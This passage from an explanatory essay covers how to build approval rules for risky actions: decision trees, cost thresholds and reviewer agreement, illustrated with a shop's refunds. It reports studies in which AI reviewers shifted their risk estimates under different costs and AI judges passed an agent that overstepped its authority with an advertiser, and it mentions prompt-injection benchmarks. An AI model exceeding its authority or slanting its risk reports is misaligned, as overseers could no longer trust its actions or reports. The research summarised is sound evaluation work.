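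Equal weights have limits. Dawes's method requires knowing whether each fact counts for or against approval, which is easy here because "yes" is always the reassuring answer. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) adds that equal weights ignore how reliably someone can judge each criterion. In the shop, checking whether a refund is within the limit takes only arithmetic, but deciding whether the customer asked for it can depend on how the clerk reads a vague message.

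A more serious objection is that a correlation doesn't account for how much worse some errors are than others. When critics raised this, Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative. A university with a fixed number of places only needs a good ranking of its applicants. This is a fair answer for admissions but not for approvals, because the shop has no fixed number of refunds to give and has to decide whether each one is safe enough. Qian and colleagues' graders also made comparisons. Both sets of results suggest that a simple score can rank requests from safest to most dangerous, but they don't show where to set the cutoff for approval.

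A score also lets good answers make up for a bad one. Suppose a customer asks to stop receiving newsletters, and the agent proposes to close their account. The proposal fails only question 2, because the customer never asked for that. It passes question 3 because the shop can reopen the account. An ordinary refund that the customer asked for fails only question 3, because the money is hard to recover. Both requests score seven out of eight, but the shop should approve only the refund.

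### Taking the questions in order

A fixed order avoids this problem because a decisive answer ends the process, so no later answer can outweigh it. In the simplest version, which researchers call a fast-and-frugal tree, each question has at least one answer that leads straight to a decision, and every answer to the last question does.

One well-known decision tree comes from a Michigan hospital, where doctors had to decide which patients with chest pain should go to the coronary care unit. According to *The power of simplicity*, the doctors were sending about 90% of these patients to the unit, although only about 25% needed it. A chart of some 50 probabilities and a pocket calculator produced better allocations, but the doctors disliked using a tool they didn't understand. Two researchers replaced it with a tree of three questions, starting with whether the electrocardiogram showed a particular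 anomaly.

In *FFTrees*, Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017) tested such trees on ten real datasets, including records of heart disease and credit applications. They built each tree from half of the cases and tested it on the rest. The trees had an average accuracy of 83%, giving equal weight to both kinds of case. Two much more complex methods did equally well. The best method averaged 86%, but it ran on only eight of the datasets. The trees needed fewer than two facts per case on average.

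Trees do badly when many facts are each only weak evidence about the outcome, because stopping early ignores most of the evidence. A score works better. If fraudulent refunds usually involve a new account, an odd delivery address and a hurried message, none of which means much alone, the shop should score them together.

A fixed order is also easier for people to use. In *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026) had 186 people, nearly all without military experience, play a soldier at a checkpoint who must decide whether an approaching vehicle is hostile. Each participant learned one of three aids based on the same three facts: a tree that allowed them to stop early, a tree that always used all three facts, or a table of risks. The aids gave identical answers, so any difference in performance came from the format.

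People with the stop-early tree made errors in 10.1% of their decisions, compared with 12.6% for the full tree and 13.1% for the table. In a surprise memory test about 15 minutes after they learned the aid, 94% could reproduce the stop-early tree perfectly, compared with 79% for the full tree and 48% for the table. The difference in errors is modest. It might grow with more questions, since eight yes-or-no answers have 256 possible combinations, but Keller and colleagues didn't test that.

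The shop can save time by starting with questions that are quick to answer and likely to settle the decision. Vatsa and Eiers illustrate this with phone repairs in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (2026). They divide the chance that a check finds the fault by the number of conversation turns it takes, then make the check with the highest result first. In their small example, this took 21 turns over eight customers, while the other orders took 22 to 30. The order mattered less in their full telephone workflow, where nearly any order succeeded as long as the agent made every check.

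### How much risk is too much

Neither a score nor a tree can be set up properly until the shop knows how much risk it will accept. The earlier comparison of average losses gives a general formula. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, given everything on the form, C_FA the cost of a false approval and C_FR the cost of a false refusal. The shop should refuse when the average cost of refusing is no higher than that of approving:

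(1 − p)·C_FR ≤ p·C_FA

C_FR ≤ p·(C_FA + C_FR)

p ≥ C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR)

In the shop, a false refusal costs $200 and a false approval costs $2,000, so a request is too risky to approve if its chance of being harmful is above 200/2,200, or 9.1%. A request with a 90% chance of being harmless has a 10% chance of being harmful, which is above that threshold, but a clerk who approves any request that is probably fine would approve it.

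The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a false refusal costs $10, because the clerk just asks for a photograph, the threshold falls to 0.5%. An average request carries about that much risk, so almost any sign of trouble would justify asking.

The answer to question 3 belongs in C_FA, not in the score, because a refund being hard to reverse makes a mistake more expensive but isn't evidence that anything is wrong with the refund. If the shop could repair a particular mistake for $50, the threshold for that action would be 200/250, or 80%.

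The same arithmetic shows when one failed answer is enough to refuse a request. Suppose half of all harmful requests fail a certain question, along with 3% of harmless ones. In an average week, 2.5 harmful requests and about 30 harmless ones fail it. The chance that a failed request is harmful is therefore 7.7%, which is below the threshold. For a "no" to justify refusal by itself, 60% of harmful requests would have to fail the question, which is 20 times the rate among harmless ones. But if a request fails two questions like this, and their errors are independent, the chance that it is harmful rises to 58%, so it makes sense to combine answers that wouldn't justify refusal individually.

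Other failed answers should settle the decision without any estimate. For example, a refund might break the shop's policy, or the answer to question 1 might be "no", which makes the other seven answers unreliable.

### A combined rule for refunds

The shop doesn't have to use only one of these methods. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, combines them to grade the agents' work. Failing certain essential checks reduces the grade to zero. Failing a "blocker" caps the grade, however good the rest of the work is, and otherwise the grade is a weighted sum. The shop's version for refunds might look like this:

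| Step | What the shop finds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The refund exceeds what the customer paid (question 8) | The software refuses it |
| 2 | The action has hidden effects, exposes data, borrows access or avoids a safeguard (questions 1, 5, 6 and 7) | The clerk refuses it |
| 3 | The customer didn't ask for a refund on this order (question 2) | The clerk refuses it, or asks the customer if she can't tell |
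| 4 | The money goes to the original card, and there was no earlier refund (question 4) | The clerk allows it |
| 5 | Anything else | The software adds up the remaining evidence and compares the chance of harm with the threshold |

Once the customer confirms that they want their money back, the coffee machine refund reaches step 4, where the clerk allows it. Allowing it is safe only if past refunds of that kind were rarely harmful, which the shop should check in its records. A refund to a replacement card goes on to step 5. An answer of "cannot tell" at any step puts the request on hold.

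### Keeping the estimate separate from the decision

The costs should change the threshold but not the estimated chance of harm. In the earlier example, 5% of refunds to a different card were harmful and the threshold was 4%, so the shop should refuse them. If each false refusal cost $200 instead of $10, the chance of harm would still be 5%, but the threshold would be 45%, so the shop should allow them.

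Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested whether AI reviewers keep the two separate. For each of 360 known problems, they collected one patch (a proposed change to software) that had passed an automated test and one that had failed, for 720 in total. The four reviewers were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 running in Codex. In the main comparison, each reviewer judged 400 of the patches twice, giving the chance that the patch would fail and a decision to accept or reject it. The reviewers also saw a warning or an all-clear from a separate model, called the monitor.

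One version of the instructions treated both kinds of error as equally bad. The other treated accepting a bad patch as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and gave the matching threshold of about 9.1%. The estimates changed by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the reviewer, although they should have stayed the same because everything else was identical.

Much of this change would have happened anyway, because a model can give different estimates when asked the same question twice. To account for this, Kudum and colleagues repeated some requests with unchanged instructions. In this smaller test, the new costs moved the estimates by 2.0 to 6.8 points more than repetition did. The difference was clear for three reviewers but not for DeepSeek, so the costs had a real effect on most of the reviewers, but one much smaller than the headline figures.

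Worryingly, three of the four reviewers reported lower risks on average when the consequences of a bad approval were worse, which makes approval more likely just when it should be rarer. Grok's average barely changed. Mistral sometimes seemed to copy the threshold from its instructions. When the monitor had given the all-clear, Mistral reported exactly that number in 37 of 80 cases, and it never did so when the instructions left the number out.

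The researchers then added up the losses, counting 10 for each bad patch accepted and 1 for each good patch rejected. Since each problem had one good patch and one bad patch, rejecting everything would give a loss of 1 per problem.

| Reviewer | Its own decisions, at 10:1 costs | Code applies the 9.1% threshold to the same estimates | Code applies it to the estimates made under equal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
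| DeepSeek | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

Every reviewer did worse than rejecting everything, mainly because their estimates had got worse. They mostly applied the threshold correctly, since the decisions of three of them matched their own estimates 88% to 98% of the time. GPT-5.5 in Codex gave the most accurate estimates when it saw no costs, but had the largest loss when it saw them.

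The code achieved the improvement in the last column by accepting at most 2.25% of the patches. Kudum and colleagues also built a system that separates the steps completely. The reviewer estimates the risk without seeing how much each error counts, the monitor adds its own score, and ordinary code combines the two and applies the threshold. When both errors counted equally, this system accepted 58% to 68% of the patches and had lower losses than one based on the reviewer's estimates alone. At 10:1 it accepted none. Separating the steps kept the reviewers from doing worse than a blanket refusal, but their estimates still weren't good enough to approve any patches at that ratio.

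The comparison with rejecting everything also depends on the mix of cases. Half of these patches were bad by design, but only 1 in 200 of the shop's requests is harmful. Rejecting every request would cost the shop about $199,000 a week, so a reviewer there could easily do better.

Kudum and colleagues tested only models, so their study can't show whether a clerk who has just heard about an expensive mistake would also judge the next request differently, though that is plausible. For a shop with a model reviewer, the case for separating the factual questions from the costs is fairly strong. Vatsa and Eiers also support it. In a simulated coding task, they gave a model's estimates of some probabilities to a standard optimisation program, which made better decisions than the model did when it chose for itself. For a human reviewer, separation is easy enough to adopt without proof. The clerk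 answers factual questions and the software stores the costs, so the manager can change them without retraining anyone.

### How Meta combines the rules

Meta uses most of these ideas to decide which changes to its software can go ahead without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. Meta built it because changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, mostly due to AI agents, and reviewers couldn't keep up.

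A change proposed by an AI agent first has to be eligible. RADAR excludes some kinds of code entirely, such as open-source projects and code subject to financial reporting law. Eligibility also depends on where the change came from. Many of Meta's agents work from runbooks, which are saved instructions for a particular job, such as deleting unused code. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have enough completed changes to judge it by, no serious incidents, and few changes that people rejected or later reversed. Each runbook also has a daily limit on changes, and Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused trouble.

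Next, a statistical model trained to predict serious incidents gives the change a risk score. Only the safest 50% of changes from trusted runbooks can continue, and usually only the safest 20% from other AI sources. A language model then reads the code, and the change can continue only if the model places every part of it in a safe category, such as a formatting fix, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any warning sign, such as a security weakness or a logic error, disqualifies the change, however low its risk score.

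RADAR combines a fixed order, a score, and a rule that any failure is decisive. It can be strict because a failed change goes to a human reviewer instead of being refused. If its checks wrongly failed 21.6% of harmless changes, Meta's reviewers would spend extra time checking them, but the changes could still go ahead.

Its risk limit differs from the threshold derived above because "the safest 50%" ranks changes without estimating how likely any of them is to cause harm. In the shop, half of all requests might be safe enough to approve, or nearly all of them might be. To set the limit by cost, Meta would need to know how often changes at each point in the ranking cause an incident.

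Meta instead relaxed the limit step by step and watched the results. After it moved one limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier approval rate, so it's unclear how much the rate increased. They report that safety didn't get worse, but Meta may have changed other parts of the system at the same time.

By then RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put about 331,000 into use. Developers reversed the changes it reviewed at one-third of the rate for all other changes, and those changes caused serious incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. These figures don't show that RADAR's review prevented any incidents, because RADAR handles changes selected for being low-risk, which would probably have caused fewer incidents even without review.

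The risk score alone could produce a large gap in incident rates, just by sorting the changes. In an example from Adams and colleagues, it flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then contain only 40% of the harmful changes, so their incident rate would be about one-thirteenth of the flagged group's. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and any runbook with a recent incident, which would widen the gap further.

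The low incident rate is still useful evidence for a narrower claim, that Meta can let this group of changes through without human review and few will cause incidents. Experts at the company examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. To find out what the automated review adds, Meta could take changes that pass the eligibility rules and the risk limit and randomly assign each to RADAR's language model or a human reviewer. Because the two groups would be equally risky, a difference in their incident rates would reflect the difference in review.

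## Testing whether reviewers agree and whether they are right

A shop with a few clerks can't use random assignment on Meta's scale, but it can test its form before relying on it. The refund rule assumes that clerks answer the questions the same way. If one clerk reads "it arrived broken" as a request for money and another doesn't, the customer's refund depends on who is working that day. The shop needs to know how often its clerks give the same answer, and how often that answer is right.

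### Trying the draft on past requests

The shop can start with 200 past requests and two clerks. Each clerk fills in the form without seeing the other's answers or the shop's original decision. If they worked together, the more confident clerk's reading would become the answer, and a badly worded question could go unnoticed. The software should also hide anything that happened after the original decision, such as a complaint from the bank.

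The manager then compares the forms question by question. Comparing only the final decisions would miss a lot, because two clerks can refuse the same refund for different reasons. Suppose the first draft produces these results:

| Question | Requests on which the clerks differed | Cause | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Did the customer ask for this refund? | 38 | One clerk counts a complaint as a request | "Yes" only if the clerk can copy out words that ask for money back |
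| 3. Can the shop undo it? | 24 | One clerk assumes the customer would return the money | "Yes" only if the shop can recover the money without the customer's help |
| 4. Does it affect only the people and things the task concerns? | 9 | The form doesn't show who owns the card | Add the cardholder's name to the request |
| 8. Is it within the limits? | 2 | Slips in arithmetic | Let the software do the sum |

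Only the first two are problems of wording. The clerks could not have learned who owned the card from a better-worded question, and even with training they would make some arithmetic mistakes. Sometimes the clerks will understand a question and still disagree, for instance about whether a loyal customer deserves an exception. The manager then has to set a policy and write it into the form.

The revised form needs a test on new requests, because the clerks have already discussed the old ones and would probably agree on them regardless of the form's wording. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), pairs of reviewers checked what AI agents had done in simulated office jobs. Working alone, two reviewers gave the same answer on 90.4% of the checks. After discussing them, they agreed on 98.7%. The 90.4% figure is the relevant one for the shop, because a clerk with a queue of requests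 normally answers alone.

### Why 96% agreement can be poor

Now suppose two clerks decide the same 1,000 requests. Each refuses 30 of them, but they have only 10 refusals in common.

| | Clerk B refuses | Clerk B allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk A refuses | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Clerk A allows | 20 | 950 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The two clerks agree on 960 requests, or 96%, but nearly all of these are ordinary refunds that anybody would allow. When clerk A refuses a request, clerk B refuses it only one time in three.

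Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what the clerks would reach if each refused 3% of requests at random. Both would refuse the same request with a probability of 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, and both would allow it with a probability of 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409. Adding these gives a chance agreement of 0.9418, so:

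kappa = (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) = 0.0182 / 0.0582 = 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. In terms of disagreements, random refusals would have produced about 58, and the clerks had 40, which is about 31% fewer.

Kappa is this low because refusals are rare. If each clerk had refused half of the requests and they had still disagreed on 40, chance agreement would have been only 50% and kappa would have been 0.92.

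Because refusals are rare, an ordinary sample of past requests is also a poor test. Only 1 in 200 of the shop's requests is harmful, so a random sample of 200 would contain one on average, and about 37% of such samples would contain none. The clerks could agree on nearly everything without the test showing whether they recognise a fraud. A better set might contain 60 harmful requests and 140 harmless ones. Some of the harmless ones should look odd, like the refund to a customer whose bank had replaced a stolen card, so that a clerk can't do well by refusing anything unusual.

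Adding harmful requests changes kappa even if the clerks stay the same. Suppose two clerks make independent errors, and each catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 2% of harmless ones.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, as in the shop's normal work | 96% | 0.13 |
| 30%, as in the test set | 88% | 0.67 |

The clerks are equally good in both rows, so a kappa of 0.67 from the test set doesn't predict the kappa the shop would find in a normal week, and it isn't comparable with one from a different mix of cases. Kappa is more useful for comparing two drafts of the form on similar sets. The manager should also look at the number of refusals the clerks have in common, which is harder to misread.

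Training and rewriting don't always bring kappa close to 1. For *ValueScope* (2024), a study of social norms in online forums, the researchers trained their annotators and repeatedly revised the guidelines, and the annotators reached 0.56 on Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two people. Agreement on some of the shop's questions, such as whether a vague message amounts to a request, may have a similar limit.

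### From overall preferences to itemized rubrics

AI developers have dealt with disagreement among reviewers for years, because they use human judgments to train models. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model designed to follow instructions, partly on people's rankings of whole responses. Anthropic trained its early assistant on people's choices between two replies. People judged each reply as a whole, so when two people preferred different replies, developers couldn't tell from their choices alone whether the two disagreed about the facts, the tone or the risk.

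Tests of AI agents now often use rubrics, which list specific things the agent must or must not do. CoworkerBench, for example, has 566 checks for 100 tasks. Like the shop's form, a rubric lets researchers find the item on which reviewers disagree. This does not establish whether a rubric also leads to better verdicts than an overall rating.

Barres and colleagues tested this with AI judges. In CoworkerBench, an agent spends a simulated working day in a job such as TV programming director, while other AI models play its colleagues. A model judge normally goes through a list of checks one by one, and the agent fails the day if it fails any of them. For comparison, five leading models read the records of 446 such days with the agent's starting information but without the checks, and each had to say whether the agent had done its job properly that day.

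Four of the models rejected only 22% to 38% of the days that the checklist judge had marked as failing. The fifth, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, rejected 69% of them, but it also rejected 30% of the days that had passed every check.

In one case that resembles an approval decision, the agent, as programming director, offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed to it. The advertiser's contract, which was in the agent's files, required that agreement in writing. The best agent made this mistake on two days. The five models read each of those days three times, and all 30 verdicts were favourable. In 19 of them, the model described the offer and approved of it. One model reasoned that the agent was entitled to schedule the slot.

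Barres and colleagues also sorted the reasons the models gave for passing over a failed check. Among checks that every quality-control reviewer had called fair, the models did not mention the problem in 47% of cases. In 39% they described the act and judged it right, and in 14% they identified it as a problem but excused it.

These three kinds of lapse need different remedies. A written question helps with the first because the reviewer has to look. For the second, the question has to state the actual rule. "Did the agent stay within its authority?" would not have helped a judge who believed the agent was allowed to offer the slot, but "Has the sales manager agreed in writing?" probably would have. The third needs a fixed rule for what happens when an answer fails.

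Part of the gap comes from the test's design, though. The checks define which days count as failures, so a judge who reasonably thinks a check is too strict appears to have missed a failure. The checklist judge also worked from the records left at the end of the day, whereas the others read a transcript. And all the judges were models, so the result doesn't show how much a rubric would help a clerk.

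The earlier results are less encouraging about rubrics. The models Pan and colleagues tested often broke the stated rule for combining criteria, and elaborate weights barely helped the graders Qian and colleagues tested.

Expert reviewers can disagree even when they use written criteria. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 155 cases to test whether agents can resist malicious instructions hidden in their working files. Three experts scored every case from 0 to 10 on six written dimensions, then labelled it "accept", "revise" or "exclude". All three chose the same label for 93 cases, or 60%.

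Chance could account for most of that modest agreement. The experts accepted 75.5%, 83.9% and 92.9% of the cases, and three people assigning labels at random at those rates would all have agreed on about 59% of them. So despite a detailed scoring guide, the experts were hardly better than chance at picking out the same faulty cases. At least two of them agreed on every case, but this means little because two of the three never used "exclude", which made a three-way split nearly impossible.

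The experts were judging whether a test case was ready for use, not whether an action was safe, so the shop's clerks might do much better. Jin and colleagues also don't describe a rule for turning the six scores into a label, so two experts could have given a case similar scores and still disagreed about whether it needed more work.

### How often people agree about agents' actions

Agreement is usually higher when people judge something an agent did. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long tasks in which one early mistake could cause harm later. In one task, a user asks the agent to buy theatre tickets for "the product leads" with the card "we used last time". The agent should notice that it doesn't know who the leads are or which card the user means. Using written criteria for each case, and without seeing the AI evaluator's verdicts, two annotators read the full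 records of 216 attempts and labelled each one safe, unsafe or technically failed. They agreed on 210 (97.2%).

The AI evaluator gave the same label as the annotators in 202 of those 210 attempts, or 96.2%. Leaving out the six attempts on which the annotators disagreed makes the evaluator look better, since those were probably the hardest. Counting all six as errors would lower its score to 93.5%.

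*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) studied harmless requests that an agent can carry out in a harmful way. For example, a manager might ask the agent to schedule a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent might put the reason on a calendar that the whole company can read. Three reviewers examined 300 attempts, and any two of them agreed on 93.3% on average. The AI judge matched the reviewers' majority verdict on 90.0%.

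However, Li and colleagues showed the reviewers the AI judge's verdicts, which may have pushed them towards the same answers. There is some evidence of this effect in CoworkerBench, where agreement between two reviewers rose from 90.4% to 94.0% after they saw the model judge's rulings. This was also their second look, so the rulings may not explain the whole increase. The shop's clerks should record their answers before they see a model's opinion.

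In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) slipped one unreliable web page into an agent's search results and wrote a checklist for each case, describing the harmful effect the page might have on the answer. People agreed with the AI evaluator that used these checklists more than 95% of the time. This is a relatively easy judgment, because the researchers knew exactly which false claim or hidden advertisement to look for. A clerk usually isn't told what might be wrong.

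| Study | What people judged | Agreement between people | Had they seen an AI verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 216 whole attempts, with criteria for each case | 97.2% | No |
| Li and colleagues | 300 whole attempts | 93.3% | Yes |
| Barres and colleagues | Single checks | 90.4% (kappa 0.61) | No |
| Barres and colleagues | 157 whole workdays | 73.9% | No |
| Jin and colleagues | 155 test cases, identical labels from three experts | 60.0% | No |

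Barres and colleagues' reviewers agreed on about nine checks in ten but on fewer than three-quarters of whole days, because a single failed check was enough to fail the day. The shop would face the same problem if it refused every request whose form contained a "no". If two clerks agreed on each of the eight questions 95% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would fill in identical forms for only 66% of requests.

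Reviewers gave the same answer on 78.8% of the checks about keeping confidences, compared with 91.3% of the rest. An agent can reveal a secret while refusing to share it, for instance by hedging in a way that gives the answer away, and reviewers may judge such cases differently. The shop will probably see similar disagreement over its question about whether data will go only to people who should have it. It could reduce the need for judgment by listing who may see what.

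These percentages don't predict how well the shop's clerks would agree. The kappa of 0.61 in CoworkerBench implies that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement, since most checks passed. Chance agreement would be far higher in the shop, where almost every request is safe.

### Asking for facts and asking for a verdict

The form asks clerks mostly about facts, and a rule turns their answers into a decision. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that this may give a different result from asking the clerk whether the refund breaks the shop's policy.

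The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a policy for school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code and had 20 people judge every item in each of two conditions.

In the factual condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a person reported any of the features. In the other condition, people read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Logically, the two methods should agree, because the code depends only on the features.

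On average, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the conditions by about 10 percentage points per item for the dress code and the comment guidelines, and by about 20 points for meals and dogs. The factual questions usually produced more violations. For meals, 37.8% of the photographs received significantly different verdicts between the conditions, and the figure was as high as 63% among photographs where people had disagreed about the facts.

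People who judged the violation directly also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. They were less likely to report a fact when it meant that someone had broken a rule, so the code didn't merely make them more forgiving about the same facts.

Balagopalan and colleagues checked some other explanations for the difference. People in the factual condition might have had a different setting in mind, so a third group answered the factual questions after reading that the clothes were for a particular setting, such as an office or school. The difference remained. The order in which people gave their verdict and listed the features also had no significant effect.

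The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a wrong accusation could harm someone, while a wrong description is only a mistake. They leave open which method is correct. The participants were online workers applying invented codes, so the size of the gap may not carry over to trained employees, and its direction could also change. In an older jury study that Balagopalan and colleagues discuss, people who first estimated the likelihood that the defendant had committed the act were less likely to convict.

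The shop's form will most likely lead to more refusals of borderline requests if it applies a fixed rule than if it asks the clerks to decide. The extra refusals could be mistakes or improvements. With the costs used earlier, refusing these requests is worthwhile if at least 9.1% of them are harmful. If the rule leads to the refusal of 100 requests that the clerks would have allowed, the manager can investigate whether at least ten were harmful.

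More precise questions should reduce the gap. The features in the experiment often required judgment, such as how big a dog has to be to count as large. The shop has the same problem if it asks whether an account is "new", because a clerk who likes the customer's message may decide that a six-week-old account isn't. Asking "Did the customer open the account less than 30 days ago?" would leave much less to her judgment.

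The shop should account for leniency, like the costs, in the threshold for refusal and not in the clerks' answers. If clerks slant their answers to spare customers, the records will understate how often warning signs occur, and any rule later based on those records will contain the same error. It may help to ask about the facts without showing which answer leads to a refusal. Experienced clerks will work that out anyway, so the manager should compare some of their answers with the shop's records.

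The gap also affects how the shop marks its tests. If the manager decides the correct answers by asking a senior colleague whether each past refund was acceptable, a form built on facts will look too harsh, even if the colleague was too lenient.

### Agreement without accuracy

Two reviewers who approve everything agree on every request but catch none of the bad ones. Kappa is undefined for them, because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. A less extreme case occurred in Yan's experiment, where nearly everyone who reviewed every action approved the unrequested phone call to the airport. The study counted that approval as a mistake.

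Shared mistakes are most likely among people with similar backgrounds, such as three clerks trained by the same manager. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers and authors were mostly researchers and engineers at a workplace in the United States, and that people elsewhere might draw the boundaries differently.

A model reviewer can be consistent and still err in one direction. When the judge in CoworkerBench graded 1,057 workdays three times each, it reached the same verdict all three times on 98.1% of them. Barres and colleagues also compared its verdicts with human verdicts on 150 days for which two reviewers agreed on every check after discussion. The judge disagreed with the people on eight days, each time passing an agent that they had failed. Those eight days were 11% of the 73 it passed.

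A single agreement figure can also hide which kind of error is common. The judge and a reviewer working blind agreed on 92.9% of individual checks. But the judge passed 29.5% of the checks that the reviewer marked as failed, and failed only 3.3% of those the reviewer marked as passed. If the reviewer is treated as correct, the judge caught about 70% of failures, which would be far more useful for the shop to know than the 92.9% agreement. The reviewer wasn't always correct, though, since two reviewers disagreed on about one check in ten.

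To measure accuracy, the shop needs correct answers that don't come from the clerks it is testing. The best evidence is what happened afterwards, such as a refund turning out to be fraudulent. The shop can check its records to see whether a refund exceeded the original payment, but it has to ask the person who set the task whether an action went beyond that task. A consensus among experienced colleagues is weaker evidence but may be all the shop has for unusual cases.

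The questions themselves also need testing. For each task in CoworkerBench, the researchers prepared one reference workday without mistakes, which had to pass every check. They also prepared 690 flawed workdays, about seven per task, and each had to fail the checks written for its mistake. Even so, a quality-control team that rated the checks called them fair in only 501 of 562 ratings (89%).

The shop can do something similar with pairs of requests that differ in one fact. One might be the $240 coffee machine refund, and the other the same refund on an order the shop had refunded the day before. If clerks give both requests the same answers, either the question is badly worded or the request doesn't show the earlier refund.

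### Measuring the catch rate with planted requests

Tests on past requests show what clerks can do when they know they are being tested. To find out what they catch in ordinary work, the shop can plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests in the normal queue.

The software creates a request that the clerk should refuse, such as a refund to a card that doesn't belong to the customer. The request looks like any other, but the software records privately that it is a test. It counts a refusal as a catch and an approval as a miss, and if the clerk approves the request, it stops the action before any money moves.

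The shop can't reliably measure its clerks' catch rate from real cases, because it gets only about five harmful requests a week and may never discover some of the ones its clerks allowed. If it plants test requests, it knows the correct answer to each of them.

A reviewer who catches every harmful request in a small test may still miss some in practice. A reviewer who misses 5% of harmful requests has a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching 60 in a row. By the usual 95% standard, a test with no misses in 60 harmful requests therefore rules out only miss rates above about 5%.

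| Planted requests, all caught | Highest miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If she misses 3 of the 60, her measured miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 12%.

The number of planted requests the shop needs depends on what it wants to decide. Suppose its clerks catch 36 of 60, or 60%. The true catch rate is then probably between 47% and 72%. That range is narrow enough to conclude that the review pays for itself under the earlier assumptions, where the break-even point was about 12%, but too wide to tell whether a new version of the form is better than the old one. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 80%, the shop would need about 80 planted requests for each version. For an improvement from 60% to 70%, it would need about 360 for each.

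At 15 planted requests a week, the shop would need a month to plant 60 and almost six months to plant 360. It could go faster by planting more each week, but even 15 would raise the weekly number of dangerous-looking requests from 5 to 20. This might make clerks more alert than usual, and the test would then overstate their normal catch rate.

The total also has to cover different clerks and different kinds of harm. If three clerks share 60 planted requests, each sees only 20, and a clerk who catches all 20 could still have a miss rate as high as 14%. If all 60 are refunds to the wrong card, the test doesn't measure how well the clerks review account closures.

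A model reviewer can judge 300 test requests in minutes. But running the same 60 requests five times is not as informative as running 300 different ones, because a model that misses a request once will probably miss it again. The judge in CoworkerBench almost always repeated its own verdict, so asking it again would have added very little information.

The planted requests also have to be realistic. If they all use invented customers with no order history, clerks will learn to recognise them, and the measured catch rate will rise without any improvement in the clerks' ability to catch real fraud. Copying past frauds avoids this, but the shop's records include only the frauds that somebody noticed, so the subtlest ones are missing. The shop could ask an employee who knows the approval form well to design some requests that would get past the form.

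Planted dangerous requests don't show how often a reviewer refuses safe requests, and a clerk who refused everything would catch every planted one. False refusals are easy to estimate when harmful requests are this rare. If about 5 of the week's 1,000 real requests are harmful and a clerk refuses 62, at least about 57 of her refusals must be wrong. The manager can compare two versions of the form using both the catch rate on planted requests and the number of real requests refused.

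## What checklist studies show about putting criteria into use

A form can do well in all these tests and still fail in daily use, because a clerk with a long queue can tick "yes" without looking anything up. Hospitals have had the same problem with the surgical safety checklist that the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008. Researchers have since measured whether patients do better when it is used, and some have filmed surgical teams to see whether they carry out the checks they tick.

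### How a checklist differs from a prediction rule

The surgical checklist tested in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three pauses. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon warns the others about difficult steps and likely blood loss. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the team has counted the needles and sponges. Unlike a prediction rule such as the Wells score, the checklist doesn't produce an estimate or a decision.

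Some of these items prevent omissions, such as forgetting to remove a sponge from the patient. Others make people tell their colleagues something they might have kept to themselves. The items are not weighted or added into a score that determines whether the operation goes ahead. If the surgeon expects heavy bleeding, the team still has to use its judgment about what to do.

The shop's form does both jobs. Its question about earlier refunds prevents an omission, and an answer of "cannot tell" makes the clerk talk to someone. The checklist studies are about whether she looked at the card at all, while the prediction studies were about what should happen to her answers afterwards.

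### Large gains in eight hospitals, almost none in Ontario

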